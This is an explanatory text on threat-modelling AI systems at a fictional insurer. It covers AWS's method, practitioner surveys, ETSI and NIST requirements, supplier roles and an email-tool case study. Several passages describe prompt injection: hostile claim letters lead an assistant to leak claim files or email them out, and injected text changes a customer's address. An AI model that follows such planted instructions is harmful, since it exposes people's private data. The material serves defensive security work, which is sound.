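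## How organisations make, use and update these threat models

A team has to record each threat it finds and make someone responsible for it. AWS's *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk* describes one way to do this, using the four questions and Threat Composer, a free tool for recording threat models.

### From a meeting to a written entry

At AWS, developers must produce a threat model before the company's security review of their work can begin. They start it during design, while the system is still easy to change. The people closest to the system own the document, and a security specialist helps them.

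AWS also wants business staff to take part. At Tarnbrook, the meeting about the staff assistant might include the engineer who is building it, a claims handler, a security engineer, and the manager who decides who may read the claim files. The handler knows what dishonest claimants write in their letters, and the engineers may not. A meeting about the fraud score would also need a data scientist and an investigator.

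Before the meeting, the engineer prepares the data-flow diagram and a list of assumptions, such as how the assistant will check who is asking a question. In Threat Composer, the team then writes each threat as a sentence stating who attacks, what access they need first, what they do, what happens as a result, and which assets are affected. In one of AWS's examples, someone with access to a public application injects a prompt and receives other patients' healthcare data. A full sentence records who could attack Tarnbrook and what it could lose, which the label "prompt injection" leaves out.

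For each threat, AWS recommends at least one control that prevents the attack and one that detects it. Each control has an identifier, so the team can link it to several threats. A control that appears under most threats, as least privilege often does, is a good one to build first.

The table shows a complete entry for the staff assistant. It follows AWS's sentence structure, with some extra fields of Tarnbrook's own.

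| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | T-07 |
| Place in the diagram | The flow from the claim files to the language model |
| Threat | A claimant who can send Tarnbrook a letter can hide instructions in it that the model follows when a handler asks about the claim. Private data then reaches the claimant, which harms the confidentiality of the claim files. |
| Type and priority | Information disclosure; high |
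| Assumptions | The assistant can't send anything outside Tarnbrook, and only staff see its answers |
| Requirements | Each prompt contains documents from one claim (C-03); the assistant's servers can't reach the internet (C-04) |
| Test | Before each release, a program plants a hostile letter in an invented claim, then checks that nothing leaves the servers and that the answer contains no text from other claims |
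| Alert | The security team receives a warning if the servers try to open an outside connection |
| Accepted risk | A letter may still cause a misleading answer about its own claim; the head of claims accepts this until 31 March |
| Owner | The assistant's lead engineer |
| Review | After any new tool, data source, model or group of users, and every six months |

The two requirements become tickets in the engineers' ordinary task list, and an engineer can close a ticket only when its test passes. The test also runs before every release, in case a later change undoes the control. The alert goes to the security team, who can check the entry to see why a blocked connection matters. AWS also uses its threat models to decide what penetration testers should try.

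Accepting the remaining risk is a business decision, so the head of claims makes it rather than the engineer. She has to reconsider it when it reaches its end date.

### What practitioners say they encounter

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Only six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

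The researchers also asked which attack would harm each organisation most. Ten chose data poisoning, and none chose attacks on the supply chain or software dependencies. Since then, attackers have uploaded malicious model files and hijacked computing clusters, so these organisations may have been worrying about the wrong part of the system. Many of the security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries had already been tested against attacks on models.

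Boenisch and colleagues found that practitioners had little awareness of security threats and put functionality first, according to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026). In 2022, Bieringer and colleagues found signs of rudimentary attacks in interviews with 15 practitioners.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. About 17% said that someone had got round one of their AI systems, but only five people described an attack on the model itself. Three of the five described evasion, and two of those three were reporting errors by self-driving cars that they doubted anyone had caused on purpose. Other respondents described data breaches, a botnet and criminals mining cryptocurrency on the respondents' computers.

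The other two descriptions involved poisoning. In one, a partner company's employees who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and either delayed or sabotaged the work. Tarnbrook's fraud model depends on labels from investigators, who might have the same motive.

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well threat modelling methods suit working developers. It applies three methods to a small company's system that reads customers' emails and uses language models to write market reports. One method extends STRIDE, and another sorts attacks by whether they target the dataset, the model or the input. The third, ThreatFinderAI, is a software tool that draws on ATLAS and the OWASP AI Exchange.

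The researchers compared the results with OWASP's ten risk categories for language-model applications, nine of which applied to the system. Together, the methods found threats in four of these categories: prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, poisoning and excessive use of resources. The STRIDE-based method missed prompt injection.

None of the methods found threats involving suppliers, unsafe handling of the model's output, excessive power to act, leaked system prompts or misinformation. Missing the supplier threats is serious because this company rents its models from a cloud service instead of developing its own.

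Seven of the company's developers read a report on the results and rated ThreatFinderAI highest on every question. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". Before adopting any of the methods, they wanted threats to appear in their ticketing system with clear owners, and they wanted templates and a short training session. They had not used the methods themselves, so their answers show their preferences but not whether they would still be using a method after six months.

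### The access that attackers have

A threat model depends on what outsiders can reach, and research papers often assume more access than companies give. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. They asked what third parties could do with the practitioners' systems, then compared the answers with earlier reviews of attack research.

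| Attack | What most of the reviewed papers assume | What practitioners reported |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | The attacker can change 10–30% of the training data (13 of 16 papers) | 30% used no training data from public sources, and another 20% took less than a tenth from them |
| Evasion through queries | 100 to 1,000 queries (8 of 11 papers) | 5% allowed a number in that range |
| Model extraction | 100 to 100,000 queries (25 of 40 papers) | 12% allowed a number in that range |
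| Evasion using the model's weights | Access to the model and its inputs | 4% gave outsiders both |

Query limits were usually very strict or absent. About 37% of practitioners allowed no queries, 16% allowed fewer than 100, and 16% set no limit. An attack can work on any system that allows at least as many queries as it needs, so one that needs 100 queries could affect about 29% of the systems.

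Access to the system as a whole followed a similar pattern. About a third of practitioners let third parties send queries and see the outputs, while a quarter gave them no access to the data, queries, model or outputs. The survey did not ask about types of deployment, but the first arrangement matches Tarnbrook's quote API and the second matches its fraud score. This is some evidence that the difference matters in real organisations too.

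The figures probably understate the danger. Grosse and colleagues counted employees and clients separately from third parties, although either could be an attacker. Nearly half the practitioners further trained models made by others, which an attacker could have backdoored before they received them. Later poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Alparslan also needed far less data than most of the reviewed papers assume.

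The researchers did not invite people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT, so the survey provides little evidence about tool-using chatbots or internal retrieval systems.

### What standards require

ETSI adopted its baseline requirements for AI as a European Standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The standard's third principle covers threats:

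- Developers and system operators shall analyse threats and manage security risks.
- Their threat modelling should include regular reviews and cover attacks such as data poisoning, membership inference and model inversion, which means inferring sensitive facts about the training data from a model's outputs.
- They shall deal with any risks that arise when someone adds or changes a setting, at any stage of the system's life.
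- Developers shall manage the risks of functions that a model has but the system doesn't need.
- Developers shall tell operators about threats they can't resolve, and operators shall tell users.
- If an outside company is responsible for a risk, operators should get assurance that it can deal with it.

The three attacks named in the principle are all more relevant to the fraud score than to the chatbot. A team that treated them as a complete list would miss prompt injection, even though the standard's introduction mentions it.

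*Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which Sotiropoulos wrote for the UK government, gives more specific advice. The government's code was the basis for ETSI's standard, and the guide uses the same four scenarios as ETSI's guide. The table compares Sotiropoulos's advice for two of them.

| Step | Chatbot | Fraud detector |
|---|---|---|
| Choose attacks to consider | Start from OWASP's list for language-model applications | Cover poisoning, evasion, extraction and privacy attacks, using the OWASP AI Exchange |
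| Review a changed setting | When users get a new way to leave feedback, look for injection through that field | When the features or the detection threshold change, look for evasion |
| Approve deployment | Hold a formal review of the threat model before each major deployment | Require a threat model before approval |
| Keep people in control | Let staff cancel minor actions, and require approval before serious ones | Explain the main factors behind each decision so that staff can intervene |

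The threat to look for after a change depends on the system. If Tarnbrook started paying claims with fraud scores up to 0.3 instead of 0.2, no data flow would change, but more false claims would pass without review. Sotiropoulos drops the formal approval for small organisations and recommends reusable templates, which the seven developers in the 2026 study also asked for.

An organisation that adopts SA-11(2), a control in the NIST catalogue behind NIST's overlays, requires a system's developer to carry out threat modelling and vulnerability analysis during development and later testing. The organisation specifies what information about threats and impact the developer must use, which methods to apply, how rigorous the work must be, and what evidence to hand over.

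None of these documents requires Tarnbrook to make a threat model. The UK code is voluntary, and so is the European Standard unless a law or contract requires it. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw conflicting ones, but this did not create a legal duty for companies. US federal agencies have to follow NIST's catalogue, but SA-11(2) isn't in the standard set of controls, so it applies only if an agency chooses to add it. Tarnbrook could copy the wording of SA-11(2) into its supplier contracts.

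The EU AI Act is binding law, but as Grosse and colleagues point out, its Article 15 names poisoning and evasion and requires measures against them only "where appropriate". The article's duties apply to high-risk systems and begin in December 2027 at the earliest. A company could use a threat model to decide which measures are appropriate, although the article does not require one.

### When several suppliers are involved

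Suppose Tarnbrook rents the chatbot's language model from one company and its servers from another, and a payment company provides the refund tool. The table shows how they might divide the work.

| Part | What Tarnbrook should get from the supplier | What Tarnbrook still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Known weaknesses, results of attack tests, and notice of updates | Test the model in its own chatbot, and limit what the model can trigger |
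| Servers | Contract terms on access, logs and incidents | Set up accounts and network rules correctly |
| Refund tool | A description of its checks, and a record of every call | Decide who may receive a refund, and protect the credentials |

If hostile text in a garage's message causes a wrong refund, each supplier can reasonably deny responsibility. The model company warned customers about prompt injection, the servers worked normally, and the payment company received a valid request from the right account. Only Tarnbrook can see the whole path from message to refund, so someone there has to be responsible for the threat, even though no one at Tarnbrook can fix the model.

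The ETSI standard defines roles by what an organisation does, and one organisation can have several. Tarnbrook is an operator because it runs the chatbot, a developer because it built the program around the model, and a data custodian because it controls the customer records. Under the standard, it must assess each outside provider and should make sure the provider follows the standard too.

Some organisations have relied on suppliers without such checks. One respondent told Kumar and colleagues that their organisation used machine learning as a service and expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. In interviews for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), some people in industry said they could not assure their clients that their AI systems were secure because they had no such assurance from their own vendors. One participant objected to applying ISO 27001, a widely used security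 standard, to AI because it assesses an organisation at one point in time.

The supplier replaced the model in June, so Tarnbrook can learn little about the current version from a certificate issued in March. Tarnbrook can ask for evidence about that version, repeat a few important tests itself, and record its trust in the supplier's training data as an assumption.

### Adding an email tool to the staff assistant

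Suppose an engineer connects the staff assistant to the company's mail server. When a handler types "tell him we need the plumber's report", the assistant now writes and sends the email. The old threat model is then wrong in at least five places.

| Old assumption | What the email tool changes | Control to add |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing can leave Tarnbrook | Hostile text in a letter can make the model email a file to an outsider | Code outside the model takes the recipient's address from the claim record |
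| Only staff see what the assistant writes | The recipient may be the claimant who wrote the hostile letter | The prompt for an email contains only documents the recipient is entitled to see |
| A handler reads the answer before anything happens | An email can go out before she has read it | She approves the recipient, text and attachments before the code sends anything |
| The assistant's account can only read | A thief with the account's password could send fraudulent emails from a genuine Tarnbrook address | Each email needs a short-lived permission from the handler's own login |
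| An attacker never sees the output | A claimant can study each reply and improve the next letter | Code limits emails per claim and raises an alert when handlers reject several drafts |

The claimant may be the attacker, so sending emails only to the claimant is not enough to protect the file. A claim file can contain an investigator's suspicions or a witness's medical details, and limiting each prompt to one claim doesn't exclude them. Tarnbrook therefore has to remove this material from the prompt before the model writes to the claimant.

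The type of human control also matters. Sotiropoulos considers it enough that staff can cancel a chatbot's appointments or office orders, but he wants approval beforehand for actions with serious legal or reputational risks. Nobody can recall an email with medical details once the claimant has read it, so the handler should approve it before it is sent. The approval screen could highlight every name, date and amount in the draft so she knows what to check.

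He also suggests considering what would happen if a system used its connections in the wrong order. If the chatbot's address tool can change email addresses, hostile text in a conversation could replace a customer's address with an attacker's, and the staff assistant would send the next reply to the attacker, even though both tools had worked as designed. Tarnbrook could confirm each change through the old address and hold emails until the customer responds.

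The review should have started when the engineer asked for permission to use the mail server. At that stage, the engineer had probably written little code, and the person who grants permissions could have refused the request until the team updated the threat model. The change would also have triggered a review under ETSI's rule on new settings and AWS's advice to review any feature that significantly changes the data flows. A check just before launch could still catch the problem, but by then the team would be under pressure to release the tool.

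The test for entry T-07 would give a second warning, because it checks that nothing leaves the assistant's servers and would fail as soon as the email tool sent a message. An engineer might respond by changing the test to allow email. To prevent this, Tarnbrook could require the threat's owner to approve any change to its test.

Repeating the analysis with an unsuitable method might not help. An assistant that can email strangers without approval has too much power to act, and none of the methods that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried found threats of that kind. A written list of assumptions gives the team a better chance of spotting the problem, because anyone who reads it can see that "nothing can leave Tarnbrook" is no longer true.

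### Other reasons to review a threat model

| Change | Example at Tarnbrook | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New data source | The staff assistant starts searching chatbot conversations | Who can write to the source, and whether the index copies its permissions correctly |
| Model update | The chatbot's supplier replaces its model | How often prompt injection succeeds, and how the model uses each tool |
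| New class of user | Garages get logins to the staff assistant | Which files they may open, and what they could gain from a false answer |
| News of an attack | Researchers find a flaw in the format Tarnbrook uses for model files | Every entry that assumes the format is safe |

A harmless feature can become a threat when a new class of user gets access to it. If garages could use the staff assistant, a garage might learn from the assistant's list of document authors which customer had complained about its work.

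Model updates are easy to miss because the supplier can change the model without Tarnbrook changing its own software. ETSI's standard recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version, test its security again, and help operators prepare, for example by offering previews and versioned APIs. Since these are only recommendations, Tarnbrook should ask for a contract term that requires advance notice of updates. It could also run a small set of injection tests every day and investigate if the results suddenly change.

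Some changes happen too gradually to trigger a review, so teams also need scheduled reviews. Sotiropoulos suggests continuous checks for high-risk systems, ranging down to annual checks for low-risk ones. A scheduled review can build on the existing threat model. If Tarnbrook's threat model for the staff assistant has 40 entries with three assumptions each, the team can read all 120 assumptions in an hour at 30 seconds each, then reopen only the entries whose assumptions are no longer correct.
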